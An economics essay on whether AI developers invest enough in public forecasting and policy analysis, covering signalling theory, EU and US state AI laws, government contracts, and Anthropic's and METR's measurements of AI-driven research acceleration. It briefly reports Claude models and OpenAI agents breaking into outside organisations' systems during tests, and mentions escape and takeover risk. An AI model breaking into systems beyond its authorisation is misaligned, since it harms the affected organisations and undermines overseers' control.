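### Does a name for candour require unwelcome findings?

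A developer can't earn a reputation for candour by publishing only good news, because any company would do that. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) showed that employers could use a degree to identify able workers, even if the workers had learned nothing useful, as long as less able people found the degree harder to get. An action that is equally hard for everyone doesn't reveal what kind of person or company took it.

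Suppose a reputation for candour is worth $30 million to any developer, and an upbeat study of AI in medicine costs $1 million. If such a study impressed readers, every developer would publish one, and readers would soon learn to ignore them. But a developer that publishes a study favouring a tax on compute loses $10 million if it would accept the tax and $50 million if it plans to fight it, because opponents will quote the study back at it. Only the developer that would accept the tax gains by publishing, so readers can tell the two apart.

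If the reputation were worth $60 million, both developers would publish. Readers could no longer tell which one was sincere, but the finance ministry would have two studies of the tax, which it needs more than it needs insight into the developers' motives. If publishing cost each developer $500 million, neither would publish at either value of the reputation. Reputation therefore gives a developer enough reason to publish unwelcome findings only when publishing costs less than the reputation is worth, so the findings that threaten a developer most are the most likely to stay secret.

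A record of smaller admissions doesn't solve this. In Joel Sobel's model (*A Theory of Credibility*, 1985), an adviser who secretly wants the opposite of what the listener wants can do best by telling the truth while little is at stake, then using the trust this earns to mislead the listener on something important. A government should therefore ask how much the developer lost by its past admissions, as well as how many there were.

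One test is the Economic Index report that Anthropic published in January 2026, two months before it launched the Institute. The company had previously estimated that widespread use of AI could add 1.8 percentage points to annual US labour productivity growth. To estimate how often Claude succeeded at tasks, its researchers had Claude analyse two million records of its own use from November 2025, half from Claude.ai and half from businesses' automated requests. In the automated requests, Claude succeeded at about 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% of those that would take over five hours. Allowing for failures lowered the productivity estimate to 1.0–1.2 points, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. Allowing also for essential tasks that AI can't speed up lowered it to 0.6–0.8.

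Anthropic sells Claude partly on the promise of higher productivity, so this finding went against its commercial interest. It was also more useful to a finance ministry than the earlier estimate. But it probably did the company little commercial harm. The data came from just before the release of a better model, Opus 4.5, and Anthropic expected later models to succeed more often. It also noted that even one extra percentage point a year for a decade would return US productivity growth to the pace of the late 1990s and early 2000s. Customers could use the failure rates to decide which tasks to give Claude, and regulators may worry less about job losses if the effects on the economy are smaller. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about fourteen times what it had been a year earlier. The report therefore supports the reply for mildly unwelcome findings, but it doesn't show what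 Anthropic would do with a finding that cost it a large part of its sales.

A developer can make its candour more believable by giving up control over what gets published before it knows the results. In spring 2026 Anthropic let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies of about 250,000 Claude conversations each. The researchers saw only summary data, to protect users' privacy. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026), the contracts let them publish results inconvenient for the company, which could review their work only for accuracy, users' privacy, confidential information and details that might help people misuse Claude. The early findings were not very threatening to Anthropic. The Stanford group found, for instance, that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of the conversations, and METR's preliminary results suggested that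 newer models saved users more time. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive, so it may be hard to repeat on a larger scale.

The right to remove confidential information could matter a lot for more sensitive subjects. When METR studied the pace of development at Anthropic, co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's redactions made the work harder for others to check, ETV Bharat reported. METR's finding of a large speed-up was awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace. But it may also have appealed to investors, to whom the company was about to sell shares.

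Amodei has given evidence that Anthropic makes sacrifices for the public good. In a reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, he listed decisions that included delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agreed that these decisions had cost the company a good deal. But they are mostly about products and politics, and a company can make such decisions without publishing analysis that hurts it. Calvin's own list included a more relevant case. After Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence that the models had the wrong goals. The company later walked this back. Its first explanation was the more flattering one, but sticking to it would have hurt the company's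 reputation because outsiders could show it was wrong.

Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the real test of Anthropic's commitment will come if serving the public becomes costly. The Anthropic Institute's agenda contains a question that could provide such a test. Asking it cost the company very little, but if the Institute's economists found that slowing the spread of AI in law firms would help the public more than it cost, publishing their estimate could lose Anthropic some of its best customers.

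## Do regulators and governments create enough demand?

A government that wants to know how fast AI should spread through law firms can legally require developers to do the analysis or fund it directly, rather than wait for a developer willing to upset its customers. A legal requirement has an advantage in a race because it can apply to every large developer at once. If they all give up the same share of their chips, they lose little ground to each other. A law can also require developers to publish findings that they would otherwise withhold, even if someone else paid for the compute.

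### What the laws require

So far, legislators have asked for much narrower work. The most demanding text is the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the code as the default way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act.

A developer that signs must divide the main risks into measurable tiers of capability and estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have already reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. Suppose a developer's models can help skilled hackers but can't yet attack a power grid unaided. The developer might estimate a 60% chance that within a year it will have a model that can, and an energy ministry could use that estimate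 to decide how soon to replace old control software.

The developer must also write scenarios for each risk, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. Some of this needs little analysis, since a risk estimate can be a single word such as "moderate". Forecasting general trends in computing or energy use is only one of eight suggested ways to gather background information.

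California's SB 53 requires large developers to report on catastrophic risks but not to make dated forecasts. They must publish a framework for managing these risks and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

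New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk and requires nearly the same documents (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315 and became the first state to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

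| | EU Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start date** | 2 August 2025 for the underlying AI Act duties | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| **Threshold for the full duties** | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Over 10²⁶ training operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
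| **Forward-looking analysis** | Dates for the next risk tier, scenarios, six-month outlook | Assessments of catastrophic risk | Assessments of catastrophic risk | Assessments of catastrophic risk |
| **Who sees it** | The EU's AI Office; the public gets summaries where needed to manage the risks | The public sees frameworks and release summaries; the Office of Emergency Services sees internal-use summaries | As in California, but a new office in the Department of Financial Services sees the internal-use summaries | As in California, but the state's emergency management agency sees the internal-use summaries; the public also sees redacted audits |
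| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### Questions outside the laws

In all three states, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The harm must also come from the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control. A developer that expected its next model to replace a million clerks over three years would not have to report that, because job losses aren't injuries or property damage and wouldn't happen in one incident.

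The state laws cover arms races even less. The definition excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so a developer doesn't have to assess what might follow if the US military used its models and a rival state rushed to respond. None of the laws requires anyone to study how countries could agree to slow down or check each other's compliance.

The EU Code has a broader list. Developers must consider whether their models could create risks to society as a whole, including risks to economic security and democratic processes, and concentration of power. A conscientious developer could therefore study unemployment. But full treatment is always compulsory for only four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Any other risk needs full treatment only if the developer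 itself identifies it as stemming from its model. A developer could reasonably conclude that unemployment depends on what every AI company does, and leave the subject to someone else.

The Code also doesn't require developers to compare policies. Its closest requirement is that a developer's report on a serious incident include what the developer recommends that the authorities do, "if anything".

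The state laws have large gaps even for dangers from a developer's own models. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed 23 measures to prepare the US for automated AI research. It pointed out that neither California's nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident in which its agents broke into other companies' systems. In most cases, developers must report an incident only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm. The two laws also don't require any disclosure specifically about automated research.

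Congress is considering bills that would go somewhat further. One of them, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require developers to report an unreleased model that had shown, unprompted, that it could substantially speed up AI research. This warning would be useful, but it would come after the model existed. IFP doesn't want the law to require companies to publish broader trends, such as how they divide their compute or how quickly their models are improving. It would rather persuade companies to share them, and limit mandatory publication to information about how they manage risk.

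### Writing for a regulator

A legal duty sets a minimum. Suppose a law requires a study that costs $3 million. The developer in the worked example, which would have chosen to spend $1 million, now spends $3 million. It stops there because the law hasn't changed what the developer gains from the next dollar. A developer already spending $4 million keeps spending the same amount.

The penalties for doing less than the minimum vary enormously. California's maximum fine of $1 million is about fifteen minutes of Anthropic's revenue, based on the year to September 2026. A 3% fine in the EU would be over $1 billion. Developers probably comply with the state laws anyway, since a publicised violation could cost them far more in lost customers than in fines. But customers are unlikely to leave just because a risk assessment is short.

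California and Illinois can also penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. A company that promises a monthly forecast of when its models will automate AI research could be penalised for missing a month, but it would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise to "consider relevant trends periodically".

The EU Code gives developers a reason to forecast late dates. If a developer can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon be unacceptable, it must take measures to keep them acceptable before it proceeds. So if an economist privately expects the next tier in eight months, colleagues might say that "between six months and four years" is easier to defend. The Code allows such a range, and the range would probably be correct, but it would do little to help a ministry decide whether to act this year.

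The AI Office can't tell from one estimate whether a wide range is honest, but it could learn more by comparing many estimates with what happens. If a developer gives twenty ranges and says each has an 80% chance of containing the true date, about sixteen should contain it. If all twenty do, the developer has probably made them too wide, because an honest forecaster would get that result only about 1% of the time if the forecasts were independent. But with four main risks and a few tiers for each, collecting twenty results could take years.

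Pooling companies' estimates might help sooner. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a Commission taskforce of Code signatories has discussed combining their estimates into a single industry view. According to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*, the Commission is considering using such forecasts. A pooled estimate reveals less about each company's plans, so a developer would lose less by being candid. Every government could use the pooled estimate if the Commission published it.

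Audits are likely to improve developers' documentation more than their forecasts. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that earlier laws rely mainly on documents that developers write about themselves, whereas Illinois adds outside verification. The Senate's text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires an auditor to report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any important deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on the result. These are sensible protections against bias, but an auditor could still confirm that a developer had done every assessment it promised without considering whether the developer had asked the right questions.

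The Code also requires senior management to oversee whether the people responsible for systemic risk get enough staff, money, information and compute, and this requirement might do more for the analysis itself. A risk team that couldn't get enough compute could point to this commitment, which OpenAI's Superalignment team didn't have. The Code sets no minimum, though, and the compute is for managing risks from the company's own models.

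Even good analysis may not reach the officials who could use it. California's law doesn't require the Office of Emergency Services to review the internal-use summaries. It exempts them from public records requests and limits access to staff with a specific need to know. The law allows the office to pass incident reports to the legislature and other agencies, but doesn't mention sharing the summaries. New York's law allows its office to share such summaries with other government bodies. From 2028, that office must produce an annual report, which can cover any development relevant to the law.

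New York makes large developers pay for the office's administrative costs, according to BillTrack50. This keeps each developer from leaving the others to contribute. If legislators extended the charge to cover research, the office could commission studies that no developer had reason to write. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the office may consider additional reporting requirements, so New York could get more forward-looking analysis than its law now requires.

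### What governments buy

Governments have become customers of the main AI developers, but mostly for products other than forecasting and strategic analysis. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for US federal agencies, announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would each offer a year's access to their chatbots for $1 per agency. Google soon offered its own for 47 cents and xAI for 42 cents. In June and July 2025, the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with the same four companies to adapt their models to national security work.

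The nominal-price deals supply general office tools. An official can use a chatbot to summarise a consultation, draft a letter or compare two retraining schemes. This makes policy analysis cheaper for agencies whose staff know what to ask and can check the answer. But the developer receives the same dollar however good the comparison is, so the sale gives it no direct reason to improve its models' policy advice. It presumably accepts such a low price because it hopes to charge more once officials depend on the product.

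The defence contracts are large enough to influence what developers build. Some of the work may well be strategic analysis, such as simulating a crisis or assessing a rival's capabilities. But a military customer would normally keep the results secret, so a labour ministry could not use them. The contracts strongly suggest that governments will pay a lot for AI, but they are weak evidence that governments will pay for analysis to inform public decisions.

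### What a better contract could achieve

In the worked example, a developer that captures 10% of the benefit of public analysis spends $1 million, when the optimum is $100 million. If a government paid it another 40 cents for each dollar of benefit, the developer would capture 50% and spend $25 million, a quarter of the optimum. That analysis would be worth $100 million to society, so the government would pay $40 million.

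This outcome is better than "a quarter" sounds, because the most valuable studies come first. Society would gain $75 million of a possible $100 million after subtracting the cost of the work, compared with $19 million when the government pays nothing. As before, the result depends on how fast returns diminish. In the chip shortage described earlier, when an hour of compute was worth $47 to a racing developer, a 50% share would produce only about $1.4 million of analysis, valued at the market rent.

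The government could get the same $25 million of work for $20 million instead of $40 million by paying 80% of the cost. The developer would then pay 20 cents for each additional dollar of analysis, which at $25 million is exactly what it gets back from its own 10% share. But the developer could bill for thousands of GPU-hours from which nobody learned anything. Paying for results avoids this, but the government would have to put a value on advice it may not have followed.

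In either case, the government needs people who can choose a good question and recognise a good answer. An agency with no AI experts might pay for fifty scenarios of job losses without noticing that they all rest on the same mistaken assumption about how quickly companies adopt new software.

### Building a capable customer

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests advanced models and develops guidelines for them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommends that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year and proposes a staff of 184. IFP notes that another think tank, the America First Policy Institute, suggested $50–100 million. IFP considers these figures a minimum, since planning for automated AI research would probably take much more.

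By comparison, Congress allotted up to $10 million in 2024 to the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. Britain's AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million a year. The proposal would therefore give the US a public institute about the size of Britain's. It would cost less than Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure every two days in the first half of 2026, and less than half of the $200 million Anthropic has committed for work with governments on AI's effects.

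Such a budget could still pay for a lot of analysis. If each of the 184 staff cost $250,000 a year, CAISI would have $38 million left. That could run a thousand agents for a little over two months at the price of Anthropic's safety experiment, or pay for 38 extensions of the jobs study that no single user would buy. In practice, model testing and security would take much of the money.

IFP thinks CAISI's independence and influence matter more than its size. It wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior official in the White House or the cabinet, and to place staff inside AI companies. Those staff could learn which projects a company is pursuing and how it uses its models internally. Governments now learn this mainly from what companies choose to tell them. The staff could also help the government ask better questions when it commissions a study.

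The proposed role is still narrower than strategic analysis for society. CAISI would inform the agencies that deal with biological, cyber and financial risks, and would draw up guidelines for a sudden acceleration in AI capabilities, including plans for moving researchers and compute away from the most dangerous work. That is serious policy planning, but someone would still have to study which towns would lose their office jobs, and the Labor Department might need its own AI analysts to do so.

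Governments could also provide the compute directly. California's SB 53 sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would support research in the public interest. The plan is due by 1 January 2027, but this part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

### When states are racing too

Even a government with expert staff and a large budget may not choose to fund public analysis. If it believes it is racing a rival state, it may instead pay developers to work faster, or pay for analysis that only its own officials can read.

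The IFP proposals contain both possibilities. They would have US intelligence agencies collect more information on Chinese AI companies and warn senior officials when Chinese development posed an imminent danger. This strategic analysis could prevent a disastrous surprise, but it would be classified, and much of its value would depend on China not knowing what the US had learned. Seven of the 23 recommendations are about extending the US lead in AI, for instance by tightening export controls on chips. IFP argues that a longer lead would give the country more time to manage the risks, and in the earlier calculations, a developer with a long lead lost less by diverting chips to analysis.

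Paying for speed would have the opposite effect. If the government promised a $14 billion contract to whichever developer finished first, the prize in the earlier example of an even race would rise from $10 billion to $24 billion. An hour of compute would then be worth as much in the race as it costs to rent. In a chip shortage, any larger reward would make analysis even more expensive.

Even a government that paid only for public analysis would probably buy too little for the world as a whole. A published study of how states could verify a pause in AI training would help dozens of countries. In the worked example, a paying country that received half the benefit and ignored the rest would buy only a quarter of the globally optimal amount, for the same reason as a company with a 50% share.

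Rivalry can also create demand for analysis that both sides can read. IFP recommends that the US use its talks with China to develop joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify compliance. Neither government would sign such an agreement based on a forecast that only the other had seen, so negotiators would need at least some evidence they could examine together. That demand exists only if both governments want an agreement, and a developer that expects them to keep racing has little reason to prepare evidence in advance.

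## Would developers do the analysis for their own use?

A developer has its own reasons to want good forecasts, even without a law or a government contract. It leases chips years ahead, sets release dates before it knows how good its rivals' models will be, and plans around rules that legislators haven't finished writing. If better forecasting had saved Anthropic 1% of the $8.95 billion it spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, the savings of about $90 million would have paid for a thousand agents for more than five months.

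Developers will therefore probably build forecasting tools even if nobody else pays for them. This is a serious objection to the claim that they would underinvest, because governments need answers to many of the same questions.

| Developer's decision | Public question that the same work could inform | What the developer has little reason to study |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips to lease for the next two years | How much electricity will data centres need? | Who should pay for the new power lines |
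| When to release a model | How long do banks and grid operators have to repair their software? | How to help small operators that can't afford repairs |
| How far to rely on AI for research | How soon could AI development outrun human oversight? | What governments should do if it does |
| Which industries to sell to | Which jobs will change first? | What happens to people who lose those jobs |
| Which new rules to support or oppose | What would each rule do to safety and prices? | Rules that no AI company wants |
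| How much to spend on security | Which states might try to steal a model? | How a theft would affect relations between those states |

The tools may also fit the public's questions less well than the company's. In his Forethought essay, Finnveden expects developers to train short-range forecasters on huge numbers of questions that AI systems write, answer and later check against the news. For forecasts of one to twelve months, developers would have enough results to learn which kinds of reasoning work. Beyond a year they would have almost no results to train on, so they would have to rely on people's judgement of the reasoning. They could use medium-range questions to test which arguments mislead people, but a company that mostly wants to know next quarter's demand might not bother to run those tests.

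Finnveden also points out that an AI system trained to predict share prices might develop valuable ideas about the world while its developer saw only the predicted prices. A trader can make money from an unexplained prediction, but a minister who has to defend a retraining budget in parliament needs the reasons behind a forecast.

### Paying too much for a head start

Companies can also spend too much on forecasting. Jack Hirshleifer explained why in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971). He distinguished discovery, which reveals something that would otherwise stay hidden, from foreknowledge, which means learning early what everyone will soon learn anyway. Foreknowledge can enrich its owner at other people's expense, as in the earlier wheat example. If nobody produces anything differently because of it, society gains nothing and loses the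 money spent on the forecast.

Suppose a developer correctly predicts that the rent on an H200 chip will rise from $5 an hour to $7, and leases 10,000 of them for a year at the old price. It saves about $175 million, and the chips' owner loses the same amount. The developer would have paid almost $175 million for that forecast, even if the chips would have been just as useful to someone else. The forecast would benefit society if it led a manufacturer to make more chips or moved the existing ones to better uses.

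Suppose that spending x million dollars on private foresight benefits society by 20√x million dollars, as public analysis did in the worked example, but the developer gains 30√x million because it also takes money from rivals and suppliers. Its captured share is 150%, and it spends $225 million when the social optimum is $100 million. This reduces society's net gain from private foresight from $100 million to $75 million. The developer still spends only $1 million on public analysis, for which the optimum is also $100 million. Its total forecasting budget of $226 million exceeds the combined optimum of $200 million, but less than half of one per cent of it goes to public analysis.

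In a race, developers have particularly strong reasons to overspend on predicting each other's release dates, because the advantage one developer gains from a better guess partly cancels the other's. A large forecasting department is therefore weak evidence against underinvestment in analysis for society.

Hirshleifer noticed one reason such knowledge might become public. Eli Whitney, the inventor of the cotton gin, could have bet on the price of cotton land, and he would then have wanted everyone to learn about his machine. A developer that has already leased its chips, or is about to sell shares, may similarly gain by publishing a forecast of rapid progress, but it would gain much less by publishing a forecast that progress was about to stall.

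### Do companies use good forecasts?

The objection also assumes that a company with a good forecasting tool would keep using it. In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied prediction markets, a tool that some companies had tried. Traders in these markets buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 sells for 70 cents, the traders collectively think the event has about a 70% chance.

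Cowgill and Zitzewitz examined prediction markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed basic materials producer they called Firm X. Google's employees traded play money that gave them chances to win prizes, on questions such as demand for a product and whether a project would finish on time. Ford's markets included forecasts of weekly vehicle sales. The conditions weren't promising, because traders were few, rewards were small, and some employees might have wanted to influence the price.

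The markets nevertheless beat the companies' own experts, reducing the mean squared error of their forecasts by up to 25%. Because this measure squares the errors, the typical error fell by a smaller percentage. If an expert's forecast of weekly sales was typically off by 1,000 vehicles, a 25% reduction in mean squared error would bring that down to about 870, which is still valuable to a company that plans production around the forecast.

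The most notable bias was optimism at Google. In an earlier study of Google's markets, Cowgill, Justin Wolfers and Zitzewitz had found that new employees were especially optimistic, and that the bias grew on days when Google's shares rose. The biases at the three companies generally shrank over time, as traders gained experience and less skilled ones left. AI developers would have reason to worry about the same optimism, because they hire quickly and their employees often own shares.

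Despite these results, few companies adopted prediction markets, and many that did later gave them up. Robin Hanson, an economist who has promoted them for decades, blames managers' incentives. A manager whose project fails would like to say the failure was unforeseeable, which is difficult if the market had put the chance of success at 20% for six months. Secrecy is another plausible obstacle, since a developer that let thousands of employees trade on the date of its next release could hardly keep the market price from competitors.

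Finnveden's less cynical guess is that forecasting methods in general help, but not enough for a good forecaster without professional experience to outcompete people who have it, and that professions are slow to change. He expects AI forecasting to spread more easily because developers already score AI systems numerically and those systems should eventually outperform human experts by a wide margin. AI forecasters would also solve the secrecy problem, since a chief executive could consult a hundred of them without telling any employees. But they wouldn't solve the problem Hanson raised. A stored forecast that a release had a 30% chance of causing serious harm would embarrass the executive who approved it, and a court might later order the company to hand it over.

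There is little public evidence so far that AI developers use their own models for strategy. METR's investigators saw Anthropic's forecasts of how a future model would perform, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic therefore does forecast privately, but METR doesn't specify there whether people or Claude made the forecasts. Anthropic has also described an "explosion of new ideas, initiatives, tools, and simulations" from employees working with its best models, far more than it can pursue. That makes it more valuable to know which ideas to choose, and the company acknowledges that Claude remains much weaker than people at choosing goals.

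### What Anthropic measured about itself

*When AI builds itself*, the June 2026 publication that contained the three scenarios, also made some of Anthropic's internal measurements public. In May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because it was measured in lines of code, regardless of quality.

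Outsiders can learn something from such a figure. Thomas Kwa of METR used it to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers were really working, though he notes that some colleagues disagree with his assumptions. Suppose researchers once spent half their time coding, and every piece of research needs fixed amounts of coding and other work. Making coding instantaneous would then only double the amount of code, so an eightfold rise would mean researchers are writing code they would previously have skipped or are using code to replace other work. An analyst would need to know which of these was happening before telling a ministry how fast research was speeding up.

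Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than without AI. The median answer in March was about four times as much, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, similar estimates that METR later collected for the most capable internal model averaged about twelve times. Yet METR estimated that the overall pace of improvement had only about doubled. People may overestimate their own gains, and when one part of the work becomes much faster, the slower parts still limit the overall pace.

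One of Anthropic's tests came closer to measuring the judgement that strategy requires. The company found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked each for a next step. A separate Claude, given the outcome of the session, judged whether the model's idea or the researcher's was better. It chose the model's idea 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

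Anthropic chose those moments because the researchers had made mistakes, which favours the models. On another 127 occasions, when the researcher's next move had been good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So the judge didn't simply side with Claude, although it could still have had a smaller bias. The decisions, such as how to investigate a crashed training run, were also much narrower than a company's strategic ones, such as whether to lease another 50,000 chips.

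### The R&D Automation Index

In September Anthropic published a broader set of figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. One of them, the R&D Automation Index, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. It uses the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

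Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. None of the work had reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. Claude models did the rating, so they were assessing Claude's own contribution.

A constant error by the rater probably wouldn't explain the rise. If the rater always mistook a tenth of collaborative work for work that Claude led, February's figure should also have been well above 1%, unless there was little collaborative work then. A change in how employees wrote about their work would be harder to detect. If they started writing "Claude fixed it" instead of "I fixed it with Claude", the index could rise without any change in who did the work.

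Outsiders can't read the Slack messages, rate a sample of the tasks themselves, or test how the result would change if Anthropic counted large projects more heavily than small ones. The company admits that AI developers have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. METR found that researchers still used the models mainly as assistants, which fits the index's 26% figure. That is a rough check on the current level, but it doesn't confirm the increase since February.

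Anthropic reports that about 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal research platform at any one time in August. The thousand agents imagined at the start would be about 3% of these. It also reports that 6% of its compute for AI R&D went to safety work in one week of July. Anthropic could use the same accounting to show how much compute goes to forecasts for its own use and how much to studies for the public, which would make underinvestment far easier to judge.

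Raj writes in *AI is now building AI* that the company plans to keep publishing these measurements and to let outside evaluators monitor them. Regular figures would be more useful to governments than a single number, because a ministry could see whether Claude's share was rising by two points a month or ten, even if it doubted the exact level.

### What reaches the public

Anthropic has published some conclusions from its private analysis, but much less of the evidence behind them. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the report still contains METR's main conclusions about risk and notes where they depended on redacted material.

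Mowshowitz notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR saw no sign that shortages of chips, data or new ideas would prevent further progress in the next twelve months, but its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. The redacted analysis would help Anthropic decide how much compute to buy and help a government judge whether it has one year to prepare or five. Officials now have to take the conclusion largely on trust.

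The conclusions can also differ between the private and public versions. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR read both versions of Anthropic's August risk report, along with other private data, and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic may not have meant to mislead anyone, since removing commercial secrets could have weakened the case for rapid acceleration. But a ministry that relied on the public version would have thought it had more time than Anthropic's own data suggested. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish said in November that the company would soon publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing.

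The text-prediction data OpenAI published in November came from a measure it had used to guide its own work for years. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reported the company's results for log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. The figure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose from about 37% to more than 45%. Pachocki associates the latest improvement with major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, even though the change in the numbers looks small.

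Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought that establishing shared safety measures was more urgent. This is evidence against the strongest version of the premise about rivals, because a racing developer published information that could help its competitors. The figures have limits as a public forecast, though. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that they cover only pretraining and are hard to compare across companies, which divide text into tokens differently. Pachocki also said that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score, so an energy ministry couldn't use the figures to predict when the first dangerous cyberattack will happen.

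Developers get the tools before the public does. Customers can use Claude for forecasting, but Anthropic's staff have better versions. According to The Indian Express, METR identified three recent unreleased models, whose training ended between July and October. Anthropic can use such a model to plan its next release, while officials use an older one to prepare for it.

### Putting forecasters inside the company

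Finnveden argued in 2024 for starting forecasting efforts inside AI companies, partly because outside forecasting groups might be unable to compete if internal models became much better than public ones. He wanted people inside to be working on the problem before then. They could plan around models still in development and build tools in close contact with the people who would use them.

His other reason is that those users, AI companies and governments, will make some of the most dangerous decisions when AI first becomes powerful enough to transform society. Finnveden thinks most of the risk of AI takeover comes from "unforced errors" by powerful people who don't want that outcome but underestimate its likelihood. If he expected people to have accurate beliefs about the danger, he would cut his estimate of the risk by more than half. Advising a chief executive who is deciding whether to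 pause a training run would therefore be especially valuable, even if the public never read the advice.

A developer's private analysis can benefit the public. If a confidential forecast persuaded a developer to delay a dangerous model, millions of people would benefit. But the developer would weigh the forecast against its other aims, and might release the model anyway if it feared losing the race. Government ministries couldn't use the forecast to object, because they wouldn't have seen it. An in-house team would also know more about the company's research than about hospitals or small towns, so it might give the company's leaders excellent advice about their models but poor advice about how those models would affect society.

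Finnveden was unsure whether the technology of 2024 was good enough to help, and worried that teams would do tedious work that better models would make obsolete. Models have improved a great deal since then, so his doubt about their usefulness is less pressing. He also suggested a variant in which an outside group consults for AI companies and impresses their staff, so that the companies will be ready to set up their own team or give the group privileged access to new models.

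Once a developer has such a team, a hundred agent-hours on a ministry's question would cost $2,200 at the hourly rate in Anthropic's safety experiment. If the answer were worth $1 million to the public, the developer would cover its cost by capturing 0.22% of that value. This assumes that it had spare chips and lost nothing to rivals or regulators by answering.

Finnveden wants AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get powerful forecasting tools at about the same time, so that they can check one another. An in-house team could help by giving officials access to its forecaster at the same time as executives, and letting them ask it questions that the company couldn't see. Otherwise, improvements in the team's work would widen the gap between what the developer knows and what the government trying to oversee it knows.

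## Can outsiders supply the analysis instead?

A labour ministry can pay to use a developer's agents if the developer won't lend them, and so can a university, a think tank or a trade union. Developers sell access to most of their models, and new models tend to be better at research than older ones even when developers haven't trained them for policy work. If that continues, developers' underinvestment may not matter much, because they will improve the tools for commercial reasons and outsiders can do the analysis.

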